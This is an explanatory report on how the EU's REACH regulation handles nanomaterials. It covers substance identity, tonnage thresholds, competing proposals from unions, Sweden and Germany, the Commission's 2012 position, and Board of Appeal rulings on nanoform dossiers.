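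For other substances, the factor would have to come from different science. In the zinc oxide experiment it was about one. Coarse carbon powder is a poor starting point for long nanotubes because it lacks the fibre shape that makes them dangerous. To set a factor for a given nanoform, a regulator would need to know its size, shape, solubility, coating and clumping behaviour, and would need toxicity tests on both the nanoform and the bulk form. By then the regulator would have most of the information that a registration is meant to supply.

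## How tonnage is counted when a substance exists in several forms

REACH counts a kilogram of a nanoform the same as a kilogram of the bulk form, but a company still has to know which kilograms to add together. Suppose it makes several hundred tonnes of coarse titanium dioxide a year and a few hundred kilograms of nanoscale titanium dioxide. If the two powders are one substance, the company must submit data on the nanoform as part of a registration for hundreds of tonnes, but if they are two substances, it does not have to register the nanoform.

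### What makes two materials the same substance

REACH defines a substance as a chemical element and its compounds, together with any additive needed to keep it stable and any impurity from the manufacturing process. The definition does not mention particle size. Companies normally identify a substance by its chemical composition, and by that test a coarse powder and a nanopowder of pure titanium dioxide are the same substance.

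Regulators faced this question before REACH. The older EU rules separated "existing" substances, listed in an inventory called EINECS, from "new" ones, which companies had to notify. The European Commission recounted in 2008 that a working group of officials had decided to treat a nanomaterial like any other substance, so it counted as existing if EINECS listed it. The group held that different properties alone could not make a substance new.

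Nickel was a precedent for one substance having several hazard profiles. Nickel powder with particles under a millimetre has a different hazard classification from solid nickel, but legally both are the same substance.

Under the guidance on data sharing, companies could treat two materials of the same composition as different substances if none of the data on one suited the other, for instance because their solubility in water differed greatly. The Commission thought that some nanomaterials might qualify for this exception and that regulators still had to work out which.

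At that time the answer also affected when a company had to register. From 1 June 2008, anyone making or importing at least a tonne a year of a new substance had to register it first. Companies that had pre-registered an existing substance listed in EINECS had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register it, depending mainly on tonnage. A firm making two tonnes a year of a nanoform could therefore wait ten years longer if the nanoform counted as an existing substance.

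### Size as an identifier

The Commission set up the REACH Implementation Projects on Nanomaterials (RIP-oN) to advise on such problems. RIP-oN 1 dealt with substance identity, and its experts examined four materials: carbon nanotubes, titanium dioxide, calcium carbonate and silver. The main question was whether size, shape and surface treatment were "identifiers" or "characterisers". A change in size creates a new substance if size is an identifier, but another form of the same substance if it is a characteriser.

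The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued for using particle size as an identifier. Composition, purity and crystal structure cannot distinguish the nanoform from the bulk form because they describe both, but particle size can. The ETUC also pointed out that properties used to assess a chemical, such as solubility and melting point, change as particles shrink.

The ETUC proposed that a material with more than 80% of its particles, by number, below 100 nanometres would be a nano substance, and one with less than 10% would be a bulk substance. Anything in between would be a mixture of the two, which companies would register as a "multi-constituent substance". If a chemical treatment covered more than 20% of the particles' surface, the treated and untreated powders would be different substances. The ETUC admitted that it had no supporting evidence for the 80% figure, and left it to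 further research to show whether 20% was reasonable.

Sweden's chemicals agency, KemI, wanted a separate regulation that would treat nanomaterials as substances in their own right and require registration from 10 kilograms a year. In 2009 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider treating all nanomaterials as new substances.

Treating a nanoform as a separate substance appeals to people worried about nanomaterials because it would need its own dossier. A company could not add it to an existing dossier and rely on tests of the coarse powder. The ETUC reasoned that nanoforms would also lose the extended deadlines, because nobody had recorded them when the inventory was drawn up in 1981.

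### Size as a characteriser

The German authorities responsible for REACH took the opposite view, which Schwirn and colleagues set out in 2014. They held that a bulk material and a nanomaterial with the same molecular structure are chemically identical and so belong in one registration. They still wanted companies to assess each nanoform separately wherever a difference in size, shape or surface was likely to change the hazard, and they wanted data at lower tonnages than for other substances.

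One practical argument against treating each nanoform as a separate substance was that regulators would have to revise data sharing under REACH, the EU's classification rules, and other laws that refer to substances. Data sharing and classification both assume that a substance has a hazard profile its makers can agree on.

Coatings were harder to classify because manufacturers can treat each nanomaterial with many different chemicals, and if every treated version were a substance, the number of substances would be practically unlimited. Under the German proposal, a coated particle is a form of the core substance if the core material makes up at least 80% of its weight, and otherwise it is a new substance.

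Even that test, which depends on the core's share of the weight, would have divided some nanoforms of one material. A titanium dioxide sphere 80 nanometres wide with a 2-nanometre layer of silica is about 92% titanium dioxide by weight, since titanium dioxide is about 1.9 times as dense as silica, and it would still count as titanium dioxide. A 20-nanometre sphere with the same layer is only about 72% titanium dioxide, because a smaller sphere has more surface for its volume, and it would count as a new substance.

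### Why the experts did not agree

The Irish Health and Safety Authority told companies that the final report of RIP-oN 1 was available but that the experts had been unable to reach consensus on its recommendations. The teams for RIP-oN 2 and 3, on test data and safety assessment, consulted stakeholders for 12 to 16 months and did produce recommendations, according to the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk (2011). ECHA used them to write new appendices to its guidance.

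RIP-oN 1 probably had to answer a legal question that more laboratory work could not settle. The German authorities and the ETUC agreed that particle size can change a material's hazards, and both wanted specific data on nanoforms. They disagreed about the meaning of "substance", and companies' deadlines, data-sharing partners and tonnage totals all depended on that definition. Neither position was enough by itself, since both required changes to other parts of REACH.

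Companies also had money at stake. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade body, commissioned the consultancy RPA to assess how separate identification would affect its members. RPA's *Impact assessment of the REACH implementation project on substance ID for nanomaterials* examined two substances in detail and extrapolated from them to the whole EU.

Whether each nanoform needed its own registration, or one registration could cover them all, stayed an open question for several more years. In the *Annexes to COM(2012)572* (2012), which contain text from its second review of nanomaterials, the European Commission accepted that nanoforms could be either forms of one substance or distinct substances, and expected that "some flexibility will be needed". Its main concern was whether a registration gave clear information on the safe use of every form. *Information Requirements for nanomaterials*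 (Christensen and Larsen, 2013), written by consultants for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, still listed the question as one to settle before any new rules could work.

### The rule that prevailed

The 2018 regulation adopted the characteriser position by defining a nanoform as a form of a substance. The Commission had already said in 2008 that when a substance exists in both bulk and nanoform, the combined volume determines whether a company must register it, when, and with how much data.

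ECHA explained in *Webinar on revised REACH annexes for nanomaterials* (2019), a set of written answers to companies' questions, that each company adds up all the forms of a substance it makes or imports, both bulk and nano. A company does not have to register if the total is below one tonne, but once the total reaches one tonne, it must register every nanoform, including any it makes in quantities far below a tonne. The total also sets the tonnage band, whose requirements apply to each nanoform.

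A company that imports a nanoform and then coats it counts the coated and uncoated powder as one substance when adding up its tonnage, because modifying the surface of nanoparticles does not create a new substance. The same reasoning applies when particles get bigger. One company made a drug ingredient at nanoscale, granulated it into larger particles, and asked whether the nanoscale stage was an intermediate. ECHA said no, because granulation leaves the composition unchanged and so creates no new substance.

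The 50% test for nanomaterials applies to the particles of a substance, not to the ingredients of a mixture. One company sold more than 10 tonnes a year of a mixture that was 10% nanomaterial by weight, and assumed it was exempt because less than half of the mixture was nanomaterial. But those sales contained more than a tonne of nanomaterial a year, so a company that makes or imports it has to register.

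A company can "opt out" of the joint dossier for a substance and submit its own data. In ECHA's *Webinar on practical advice for registering nanoforms* (2020), a company asked whether it could opt out for a nanoform that it made at 1 to 10 tonnes a year, and register it in that band, when the joint registration was for more than 1,000 tonnes. ECHA answered that the company must register each form in a band based on its own total tonnage across all forms. Other companies' tonnage does not count towards that total, so a small producer may still need to submit less data than the larger companies in the joint registration.

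Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a registered substance is in nanoform, because ECHA requires registrants to state only the total quantity and makes a breakdown by form optional. A dossier for 600 tonnes could therefore cover 400 kilograms of nanoform or 400 tonnes.

### Three companies

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the rule. Firm A makes 600 tonnes a year of a substance in bulk form and 0.4 tonnes as a nanoform. Firm B makes 0.9 tonnes of one nanoform and nothing else. Firm C makes two nanoforms of the same substance, 0.6 tonnes of each.

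| Company | If all forms count as one substance (the present rule) | If each nanoform were a separate substance |
|---|---|---|
| A: 600 t bulk, 0.4 t nanoform | Registers 600.4 t and owes data for the 100–1,000 tonne band on both forms | Registers 600 t of bulk and owes nothing on the nanoform |
| B: 0.9 t of one nanoform | Owes no registration | Owes no registration |
| C: 0.6 t each of two nanoforms | Registers 1.2 t and owes data for the 1–10 tonne band on both nanoforms | Owes no registration |

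The nanoform is less than 0.07% of firm A's output, but the firm must provide as much information on it as on the rest. It must describe the nanoform, supply the Annex VII and VIII data, propose any missing Annex IX tests, such as the 90-day animal study, and cover the nanoform in its chemical safety report. It can use studies of the bulk form instead of new tests if it explains scientifically, for each required property, why they are adequate for the nanoform.

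Firm A has a strong reason to try. If a set of tests on the nanoform cost €100,000 (the invented figure from earlier), that would be €250 for every kilogram of nanoform the firm makes in a year, compared with about 17 cents per kilogram if it spread the cost over all 600 tonnes. The firm could also stop making the nanoform, or leave it to a separate legal entity, which would have no duty to register because its total would be only 0.4 tonnes.

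Under this rule, a specialist company that made only the same 0.4 tonnes of nanoform would not have to register it, though its workers and customers would face the same hazard as firm A's. Firm A has to register its nanoform only because it also makes 600 tonnes of a different powder. This is hard to defend on grounds of risk, but it means that large chemical producers cannot ignore their small nano product lines.

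Firm B does not have to register under either approach, because its 900 kilograms are 100 kilograms short of the one-tonne threshold, even though they may contain far more particles and surface area than several tonnes of a coarse powder. ECHA confirmed that a company below the threshold need not register even if it has already declared the material to France's inventory of nanomaterials, which has different tonnage thresholds. The European Commission noted in 2008 that a supplier of a dangerous substance must still provide a safety data sheet whatever the quantity, and that a company may register voluntarily below one tonne. But a firm that has never had to test its nanoform may not know whether it is dangerous.

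Firm C has to register only because the rule adds together the tonnages of its two products. It has to meet only the lowest band's data requirements, and may have to supply even less if the nanoforms are soluble, because ECHA says a soluble nanoform below 10 tonnes may not meet the criteria that trigger the full Annex VII tests. If the two qualify as a set of similar nanoforms, firm C can submit the same data for both.

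### Why splitting protects only with a lower threshold

For these three companies, treating every nanoform as a separate substance would produce fewer registrations of nanoforms. Three of their four nanoforms require registration under the present rule, and none would if the companies counted each one separately. The threshold applies to each substance's tonnage, and dividing a fixed tonnage among more substances makes each share smaller.

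The effect grows with the number of products. Suppose a company makes 12 tonnes of nanoscale zinc oxide a year in 20 grades, each with a different coating, at 0.6 tonnes a grade. Under the present rule, the company is in the 10–100 tonne band, so it must submit Annex VII and VIII data and a chemical safety report. If each coating created a new substance, the company would have 20 substances, each below one tonne, and would not have to register any of them.

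Splitting would also reduce the information required on nanoforms that stayed above one tonne. If a company makes more than 1,000 tonnes of a substance, including 5 tonnes of a nanoform, the requirements of all four annexes apply to the nanoform under the adding-up rule. If the nanoform were counted as a separate substance, only Annex VII would apply to it.

The ETUC, which supported the identifier approach, conceded that many nanoforms might escape registration because their tonnage would no longer count towards the total for the substance, and it asked for changes to the registration requirements to prevent that. Schwirn and colleagues criticised the approach on the same grounds, arguing that treating each nanoform as a substance would require very low tonnage triggers. KemI's threshold of 10 kilograms would be low enough in the examples here, since companies A, B and C would have to register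 all four nanoforms and the zinc oxide company all 20 grades.

Even a very low threshold would need a clear test of when two nanoforms differ, or a company could vary its products to keep each form below the threshold. KemI proposed no such test for nanoforms of the same composition. Deliberate evasion would be unlikely, because a company would need more than 1,200 grades to keep 12 tonnes below a 10-kilogram threshold. Duplicate testing and paperwork would be a more realistic problem, since twenty slightly different grades could require twenty dossiers, and perhaps twenty sets of animal tests, where a few representative ones would have been enough.

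However, regulators could lower the threshold without adopting the identifier approach. If the threshold fell to 100 kilograms and companies still added all forms together, firm B would have to register. The identifier approach can add protection only for nanoforms that are still above the threshold when counted separately, because companies would then have to give each one its own dossier. This was a real advantage in 2008, when a company could cite tests on a coarse powder without saying whether they applied to the nanoform. The advantage shrank after the 2018 amendments required registrants to describe each nanoform.

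### The quantity gap and the information gap

Firm B is an example of the quantity gap, where a company makes too little of a material, by mass, to have to register it. The gap's size was disputed from the start. In the European Commission's 2008 discussions, several stakeholders believed that companies made or imported many nanomaterials at less than a tonne each. The chemical industry expected most nanomaterials then on its markets to be registered, because companies made the majority in high volumes. The Commission said it needed a fuller picture before drawing conclusions.

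The information gap arises when a company has registered the substance, but the data describe a form other than the nanoform on sale. Firm A would have this gap if its dossier contained only tests on the coarse powder, with no justification for applying them to the nanoform. Firm C could have a smaller gap if it tested only one of its two nanoforms and assumed that the other behaved the same way.

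Schwirn and colleagues reported that the early dossiers ECHA received contained hardly any information on nanomaterials, and that most companies that did include some did not say which nanoform they had tested. In the second registration round, which ended in May 2013, companies registered only four substances as nanomaterials. That figure doesn't measure how many nanoforms were missing, since some may have been below one tonne and others may have been included in ordinary dossiers without a label.

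The two gaps need different remedies. Better data requirements can close the information gap for firm A, and ECHA can check its dossier and demand what is missing. Neither affects firm B, which has no dossier. A lower threshold would require firm B to register, but its dossier could also have an information gap if the required tests did not suit nanoforms. If regulators had made each nanoform a separate substance and kept the one-tonne threshold, firm A's 0.4 tonnes would have moved from the information gap into the quantity gap, where ECHA has no registration to correct.

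## The argument that tonnage thresholds under-regulate nanoforms, premise by premise

Firm B makes 0.9 tonnes of one nanoform and registers nothing. Firm A makes a small amount of a nanoform under a high-tonnage registration that may contain no useful tests on it. Critics usually made the same complaint about both cases, that a law based on weight requires too little information about nanomaterials. Their argument has the following steps.

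1. REACH uses tonnage as a stand-in for risk. The more of a substance a company makes or imports, the more it must find out and report.
2. The legislators chose the quantities with bulk substances in mind.
3. A kilogram of a nanoform can do more harm than a kilogram of the bulk form.
4. Companies use nanoforms in small amounts that end up spread over many products and places.
5. So tonnage understates the risk from some nanoforms, and companies owe less information about them than that risk warrants.

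Schwirn and colleagues link the third and fourth steps. Because a nanoform has a large surface area per gram, a manufacturer often needs less of it to get the same technical effect, so a small tonnage can go into many products.

Suppose a manufacturer puts five tonnes of a coarse additive into a million tins of paint a year, then finds that 500 kilograms of a nanoform does the same job (the figures are invented). If the nanoform is ten times as harmful per kilogram, and the same share of it reaches people, the risk to painters is unchanged, but the company no longer has to register. If the nanoform is no more harmful per kilogram, the risk has fallen by nine-tenths and a lighter duty is appropriate. The argument holds only where usefulness and harm per kilogram rise together. That is plausible for insoluble particles whose effects depend on their surface, but not for a substance like the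 zinc oxide in the algae test, which was equally toxic in coarse and nano forms.

Schwirn and colleagues argue from uncertainty about the toxicity, environmental behaviour and exposure of nanoforms, and they invoke the precautionary principle. They do not claim that nanoforms are generally more toxic. Their argument is easier to defend than a claim about known harm, but it does not settle how much a company should have to spend to reduce the uncertainty.

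### One complaint, two arguments

The five steps establish only the quantity gap. To argue that firm B should register, a critic must also show that its nanoform is harmful enough, and reaches enough people, for 900 kilograms to matter. The same applies to requiring more from companies between 1 and 10 tonnes, which must register but don't have to provide a 28-day animal study or a chemical safety report.

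The information-gap argument requires much less. A critic has to show only that a nanoform's hazards can differ from those of the bulk form, and that REACH did not oblige companies to say which form they had tested. The nanoform doesn't have to be more hazardous, because a test on the wrong form is uninformative either way. The argument also applies to large quantities. Before the 2018 amendments, a company making 5,000 tonnes of a nanoform could have submitted a dossier full of tests on coarse powder.

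### The Royal Commission and the European Parliament

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, reported on novel materials in 2008. Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, who had written a background study for the inquiry, summarise its conclusions in *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009). The Commission saw a plausible basis for concern that some nanomaterials might cause harm, and recommended precaution. It called for a partial revision of REACH, mandatory reporting of the manufacture and use of nanomaterials, and an early warning system.

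The European Commission concluded in the same year that existing law covered the risks in principle and mostly needed better implementation. The European Parliament disagreed in a non-binding resolution of April 2009, arguing that a law cannot address risks when nobody has the data or methods to assess them. The vote was close to unanimous. The Parliament's official summary, *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, records 362 votes to 4, while Nanowerk (2009) reported 391 to 3. Political groups from the left and the Greens to the centre-right had jointly proposed the text.

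Bergeson (2009), in *European Parliament Urges the Labeling of Nanomaterials in Consumer Products*, reports that the Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate the need to review REACH on specific points. Schwirn and colleagues list four of them, each of which would have changed something different:

| The Parliament's request | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Simplified registration below one tonne | Companies like firm B would have to register |
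| All nanomaterials considered as new substances | Nanomaterials would lose the extended deadlines and need their own dossiers |
| A chemical safety report, with exposure assessment, for every registered nanomaterial | The report would start at 1 tonne instead of 10 |
| Notification of all nanomaterials on the market, including those in mixtures and finished articles | Regulators would learn what was on sale, whatever the quantity |

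The Parliament wanted the exposure assessment to apply "irrespective of hazard identification", as quoted by Nanowerk. Under REACH, a company estimates exposure only if it has found its substance hazardous, which is a weak safeguard if the hazard tests used the wrong form. The Parliament did not say how far below one tonne registration should begin.

Environmental and consumer groups welcomed the vote, while industry groups warned that "improper" regulation could stifle a growing industry. In its formal reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution on regulatory aspects of nanomaterials* (2009), the European Commission promised to pay particular attention to the Parliament's points on REACH and to report in 2011.

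### The Swedish and German thresholds

KemI's proposed annual threshold was a hundredth of the one in REACH, but companies and regulators had already worked with a 10-kilogram threshold under the earlier directive on new substances.

Three German agencies, responsible for workplace safety, consumer risk and the environment, published a more detailed scheme at the suggestion of the Federal Environment Ministry. CosmeticsDesign-Europe reported it in February 2013 in *German agencies attempt to tackle nanomaterials in EU regulation*. The German competent authorities' background paper *Nanomaterials and REACH* explains how it would work.

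The duties would start at 100 kilograms a year, counting all of a company's nanoforms of one substance together. The company would report the identity of the substance, a basic description of its nanoforms, their uses, and any data it already held. It would not have to commission toxicity tests.

At one tonne, the company would have to meet the requirements of a new annex for nanomaterials and assess the safety of every nanoform in a chemical safety report, which REACH requires only from 10 tonnes. The test for short-term poisoning would use inhalation instead of swallowing, and the company would add two genetic tests on mammalian cells, which a bulk substance needs only from 10 tonnes.

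The agencies included a rule to remove the incentive to split a product into many nanoforms. In their example, a company makes 200 tonnes of a substance as four nanoforms, each under 100 tonnes. The company would still have to supply the data for the 100-tonne band on the most relevant nanoform and justify its choice of that nanoform. For the other three, it would supply the data required at their own tonnages.

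Applied to the three hypothetical companies, the proposals give these results:

| Company | Present rule | German proposal | KemI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 600 t bulk, 0.4 t nanoform | Data for the 100–1,000 tonne band on the nanoform | Identity, description and uses of the nanoform | Registers the nanoform as its own substance |
| B: 0.9 t of one nanoform | Nothing | Identity, description and uses | Registers the nanoform |
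| C: 0.6 t each of two nanoforms | Data for the 1–10 tonne band on both | Nano-specific data on the more relevant nanoform, a description of the other, and a safety report on both | Registers both, if they count as different substances |

Under the German proposal, firm A would apparently have to submit less data on its nanoform than it does now, because the agencies counted only nanoforms towards the tonnage, while the present rule also counts the 600 tonnes of bulk powder. A lower threshold can therefore produce more registrations but less data on some nanoforms.

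Neither threshold is based on toxicology. Schwirn and colleagues, who work at one of the three agencies, justify 100 kilograms by the structure of REACH, whose tonnage bands increase by factors of ten. That threshold would suit a nanoform ten times as potent as the bulk form, but it might be too high for long carbon nanotubes and needlessly low for zinc oxide in water.

### What the Commission refused in 2012

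In its October 2012 report, which was at least nine months late, the Commission declined to lower the registration threshold or to require safety reports at smaller quantities. The European Commission's *Nanomaterials* (2012), a question-and-answer memo published with the report, gave three main reasons. More than 99.9% of nanomaterials, by production volume and sales, came from production above one tonne a year. Companies used most small-volume nanomaterials in ways that exposed few people. And like other chemicals, some nanomaterials were toxic and some were not.

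The memo confirmed that nanomaterials had the same phased deadlines as any other substance. High-volume substances and the most dangerous chemicals came first, partly so that small companies could learn from the first round. This supports the critics' premise that nobody had fitted the tonnage thresholds to nanoforms, but it doesn't help their case much, because a threshold can suit a material that the people who set it never considered.

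The premise that tonnage stands in for risk is also only partly true. Legislators used volume as a sign of exposure, but they also set a minimum quantity so that companies could afford the assessment. An exemption at 900 kilograms is therefore not evidence that anyone judged the material safe. A critic who wants a lower threshold has to show that the extra information would be worth its cost.

### What the 99.9% figure measures

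The memo presented the 99.9% figure as a correction to public suggestions that many nanomaterials fell below the threshold. But the figure is a percentage of production by weight, and two materials account for nearly all the weight. According to a footnote in the European Commission's 2012 review, carbon black makes up about 85% of the tonnage and synthetic amorphous silica another 12%.

The world total was about 11 million tonnes, so carbon black and silica made up roughly 10.7 million and everything else about 330,000. If up to 0.1% of the total came from production below one tonne, that would be as much as 11,000 tonnes a year, or about 3% of the nanomaterials other than carbon black and silica. That would be enough for at least 11,000 separate products, each made in quantities just under a tonne a year.

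The European Commission gave a count of substances in the same memo. It estimated that 20 to 30 nanomaterial substances on the European market were produced in significant quantities, and that several hundred to a few thousand more were produced in low quantities. To see how this fits with the 99.9%, take 25 high-volume substances and 1,000 low-volume ones, and assume that each low-volume substance amounts to 500 kilograms a year:

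| | Substances | Share of substances | Tonnes a year | Share of tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-volume | 25 | 2.4% | 10,999,500 | 99.995% |
| Low-volume | 1,000 | 97.6% | 500 | 0.005% |

The 500-kilogram figure is invented, and the calculation combines European counts with a worldwide tonnage. The table therefore shows only that substances above the threshold could account for nearly all the weight even if nearly all substances were below it.

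The count is also weak evidence because the Commission did not define "low quantities" as below one tonne, and it said that it was often unclear whether companies used these substances in products or mainly in research. The share of marketed nanomaterials below the threshold could therefore have been small or very large without changing the 99.9% figure. CHEManager's *Beyond REACh*, an article from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, states that the threshold excludes most nanomaterials from registration. It gives no figure, but its claim is compatible with the Commission's if "most" refers to the number of materials and the Commission's figure refers to their weight. Better evidence would have to come from registers with much lower thresholds, such as the French and Belgian ones, which start at 100 grams a year.

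When it defined nanomaterials, the European Commission had also accepted that weight is misleading. *Types and uses of nanomaterials, including safety aspects* (2012), a staff paper published with the review, explains that the definition counts particles because a few large, heavy ones can distort a distribution by mass. Carbon black and silica similarly distort the market total.

The memo also makes a claim based on a count of materials, which answers the critics better. According to the memo, with a few exceptions, manufacturers each make clearly more than one tonne a year of the nanomaterials under public debate. If so, the threshold did not exempt most of the nanoscale titanium dioxide and zinc oxide that people were worried about.

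Nanosilver may be one of the exceptions. By the memo's estimate, roughly 20 tonnes are used worldwide, so at most 20 companies could each make a tonne or more. A company that also makes ordinary silver by the tonne would still have to register its nanosilver, because the two tonnages are counted together. Nanosilver sold as a disinfectant also comes under the EU's biocide law, where approval of an active substance does not cover its nanoform unless the nanoform is explicitly mentioned.

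### Whether small-volume nanomaterials stay enclosed

The Commission said that companies mostly used small-volume nanomaterials in technical applications such as catalysts, or fixed them inside solids or equipment, so consumers and the environment would probably encounter little of them. This point would matter even if thousands of nanomaterials fell below one tonne.

This leaves out the workers who make the powder, fill the bags and mix it into the solid. The best evidence of greater harm per kilogram concerns inhaled dust, which mainly endangers these workers. The memo acknowledged that workplace law had no specific provisions on nanomaterials in 2012, although a study was under way.

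The Commission also had little data to check its view against. In the same memo, it described information on exposure as scarce, because few methods could detect nanomaterials in complex materials or in the environment, and said that little was known about what happened to them as waste. It inferred from the kinds of use that exposure was "likely to be limited."

Uses can also change after a material leaves the factory. Rafols and colleagues describe titanium dioxide nanoparticles that pass from their producer to a maker of self-cleaning tiles, then to builders and households, where someone eventually drills into the tiles. Manufacturers sell nanomaterials mainly to other manufacturers, who can find new uses for them at each stage, so a company that produces a few hundred kilograms may not know whether the material will end up in a sealed device or on a bathroom wall.

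The critics had no better evidence for their premise. Schwirn and colleagues say that nanoforms allow wide use at low mass, but they don't measure how widely nanoforms made below one tonne are spread. The tile example involves a material that many companies make in large quantities. Both sides reasoned from typical uses, and neither could show what happened to small-volume materials as a group.

The German 100-kilogram step would have provided some of the missing facts, because companies would have had to report their uses. Regulators could then have exempted the enclosed materials from further requirements, much as REACH reduces the requirements for intermediates under strict control.

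### Toxic in some cases

The Commission relied on SCENIHR's finding that nanomaterials are toxic in some cases and not in others. This refutes the view that every nanoform deserves heavier duties, but the critics' argument requires only that some do. SCENIHR also recommended assessing nanomaterials case by case, which a regulator cannot do for a material if no company has to supply data on it.

The comparison with ordinary chemicals is a more serious objection. A potent dye made at 900 kilograms a year also escapes registration, and few critics of the nano rules proposed registering every chemical made at 100 kilograms a year or more. Critics who accept the gap for the dye have to explain why it is unacceptable for a nanoform.

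The relationship between surface area and harm gives the argument's defenders part of an answer. For inhaled particles that dissolve poorly, a finer powder tends to be more harmful per gram, and less of it may be needed to do the same job. Dyes have no such general link between potency and the amount needed. This answer does not apply to nanoforms that dissolve quickly or stay fixed in a solid, so it supports special treatment for only some nanoforms.

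The German authorities also argued that regulators know less about nanoforms than about bulk substances, which usually come with laboratory tests and sometimes with studies of workers. Data on nanomaterials were mostly scarce, and many studies had not described the tested sample well enough to compare results. The Commission replied to concerns of this kind that toxic effects appeared at high or very high doses, and that scientists disagreed about whether people ever receive such doses.

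By 2012, other EU laws had nano-specific provisions for some of the uses with the most human exposure, including cosmetics, biocides and some food uses. The gap left by tonnage thresholds is therefore limited to uses such as paints, plastics and industrial processes, and above all to workplaces where people handle the powders.

### Cost and missing test methods

In 2013 the Commission consulted the public on changing the REACH annexes for nanomaterials. Schwirn and colleagues report that it received 142 responses, 49% of them from industry, 12% from national authorities and 7% from consumer associations and non-governmental organisations. Of the responses, 38% favoured looser requirements and 31% tougher ones. Opinion was divided, but because respondents chose to take part, these shares don't measure how much support each side had overall.

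Some stakeholders thought no change was necessary because REACH already required every use of a substance to be safe. The German authorities answered that nothing in REACH triggered a binding duty to consider nano-specific properties.

Cost is the main reason to hesitate over a much lower threshold. At the invented price of €100,000 used earlier, a set of tests adds €100 to each kilogram of a substance made at one tonne a year, €1,000 at 100 kilograms and €10,000 at 10 kilograms. According to the memo, small and medium-sized companies are more likely to make low-volume substances, so they would bear much of the cost.

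The Commission's own figure strengthens this objection. If more than 99.9% of sales by value came from production above one tonne, then substances below it earned less than about €20 million a year in a market of roughly €20 billion. Testing 1,000 such substances at €100,000 each would cost €100 million, or five years of their combined sales. The estimate is crude, since companies could share data and might not need every test for each substance. But it suggests that requiring a full dossier at very low tonnages would drive many small products off the market. A simplified registration without new tests avoids most of this cost.

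Supporters of lower thresholds acknowledged that the test methods were a separate problem. According to Schwirn and colleagues, the standard guidelines for measuring how a substance dissolves and attaches to soil did not work for nanomaterials. No guideline existed for how particles disperse or change in the environment, and researchers had no technique for checking predicted concentrations against real ones.

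Even deciding whether a powder was a nanomaterial was hard. The German competent authorities wrote that there were no generally recognised, standardised methods for the necessary measurements, which could make enforcement difficult. One of the agencies was working with the University of Magdeburg on automated image recognition to count particles in workplace samples, and hoped to have a pilot by 2014.

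Poor measurement methods also affect the cheap 100-kilogram step, because even a basic description of a nanoform depends on measuring its particles. But a company making 500 tonnes had the same difficulty, and nobody proposed exempting it from registration for that reason. Poor methods are a reason to improve the tests and interpret early results cautiously, but only a weak reason to prefer one threshold over another.

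### How much of the argument stands

The Commission accepted most of the argument about the information gap. By February 2012, companies had ticked the voluntary "nanomaterial" field in only seven registrations, and in 18 notifications under the separate classification law. Many other dossiers did not make clear which forms they covered. The Commission blamed this partly on a lack of detailed guidance and the general wording of the annexes, and said it might amend the annexes.

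The quantity-gap argument is only partly proven. Some nanoforms do more harm per kilogram than the bulk form, at least in rat lungs, and legislators did not design the thresholds around them. But nobody had shown how many harmful nanoforms companies sold below one tonne, or that those nanoforms spread widely. The evidence justifies asking companies what they make and what they use it for, as the German agencies proposed from 100 kilograms, but not requiring full test data from 10 kilograms, where the cost per kilogram is highest and the benefit is unknown.

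The legal procedure also gave critics a realistic chance of getting better data on registered nanoforms, but almost no chance of a lower threshold. Schwirn and colleagues explain that the thresholds for registration and for the safety report are in the main text of REACH, which only the Parliament and the member states' governments can amend, acting together. The Commission could revise the annexes faster, through a committee of national officials, without reopening the whole law. A majority of member states supported this, at least as a first step. Schwirn and colleagues suspected that the Commission also preferred the committee route because it had a stronger position there than in the ordinary legislative process.

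## What the 2018 amendments to the REACH annexes changed and what they left alone

Before 2020, a company registering a substance under REACH did not have to say which physical forms its dossier covered. Under Annex VI it reported the substance's name, formula, purity, impurities and spectra. A maker of coarse titanium dioxide and a maker of the nanoscale powder could give much the same answers, so ECHA often could not tell from a dossier whether a company sold a nanoform. ECHA tried to get the missing details one dossier at a time, but several companies appealed and won. Their appeals made it more urgent for the Commission to amend the annexes, which it had been considering since 2012.

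### What the Board of Appeal let ECHA ask for

ECHA can demand more information from a registrant in two main ways. In a compliance check, its staff compare a dossier with the lists in the annexes. In a substance evaluation, a national authority investigates a substance that may pose a risk, and ECHA can then ask for data that are not on those lists. A company that objects can go to ECHA's Board of Appeal, which in these cases consisted of a chairman, a lawyer and a technical expert.

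The Board first ruled on nanomaterial dossiers on 12 October 2016, according to *First BoA Decisions Issued on Nanomaterial Dossier Evaluations Under REACH* by Steptoe, the law firm that represented the companies. It annulled four compliance-check decisions on silicic acid, aluminium sodium salt, a synthetic powder made from aluminium sulphate and sodium silicate. ECHA had told the companies to report separately on each "grade" of the powder, including its particle sizes and any surface treatment.

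In its *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016) on one of the four appeals, by the French company Rhodia Opérations, the Board objected to ECHA's vocabulary. ECHA had defined a grade in one place as a composition in a specific form, such as a powder or an ultra-fine powder, and in another by its chemical proportions, phase and form. Rhodia could not tell whether "powder" was a grade or a form, or how different two grades had to be before it reported them separately. ECHA had also asked for information on "nanoforms", a word that appeared in neither REACH nor the Commission's 2011 recommendation, although Rhodia had made clear that it was registering the whole substance as a nanomaterial.

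ECHA argued that protecting health took precedence over economic considerations. The Board answered that Rhodia objected to the request's lack of clarity, not its cost, and that a clear request would protect health better because the answers would be more complete. It annulled the decision only because the request was unclear, and did not say whether ECHA could have asked for the same data in clearer words.

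The titanium dioxide case settled that question. After a compliance check, ECHA issued a decision in June 2014 asking Tioxide Europe, a pigment manufacturer, which crystal phases, nanoforms and surface treatments its registration covered, according to ECHA's *Board of Appeal decision in an appeal concerning the registration requirements* (2017). Nine companies appealed, arguing that ECHA had no power to ask for so much detail about a substance's identity, and the Board of Appeal annulled the decision in March 2017. In a paper for its Management Board, ECHA (2017) took the ruling to mean that it could not demand these details unless the legal text explicitly required them.

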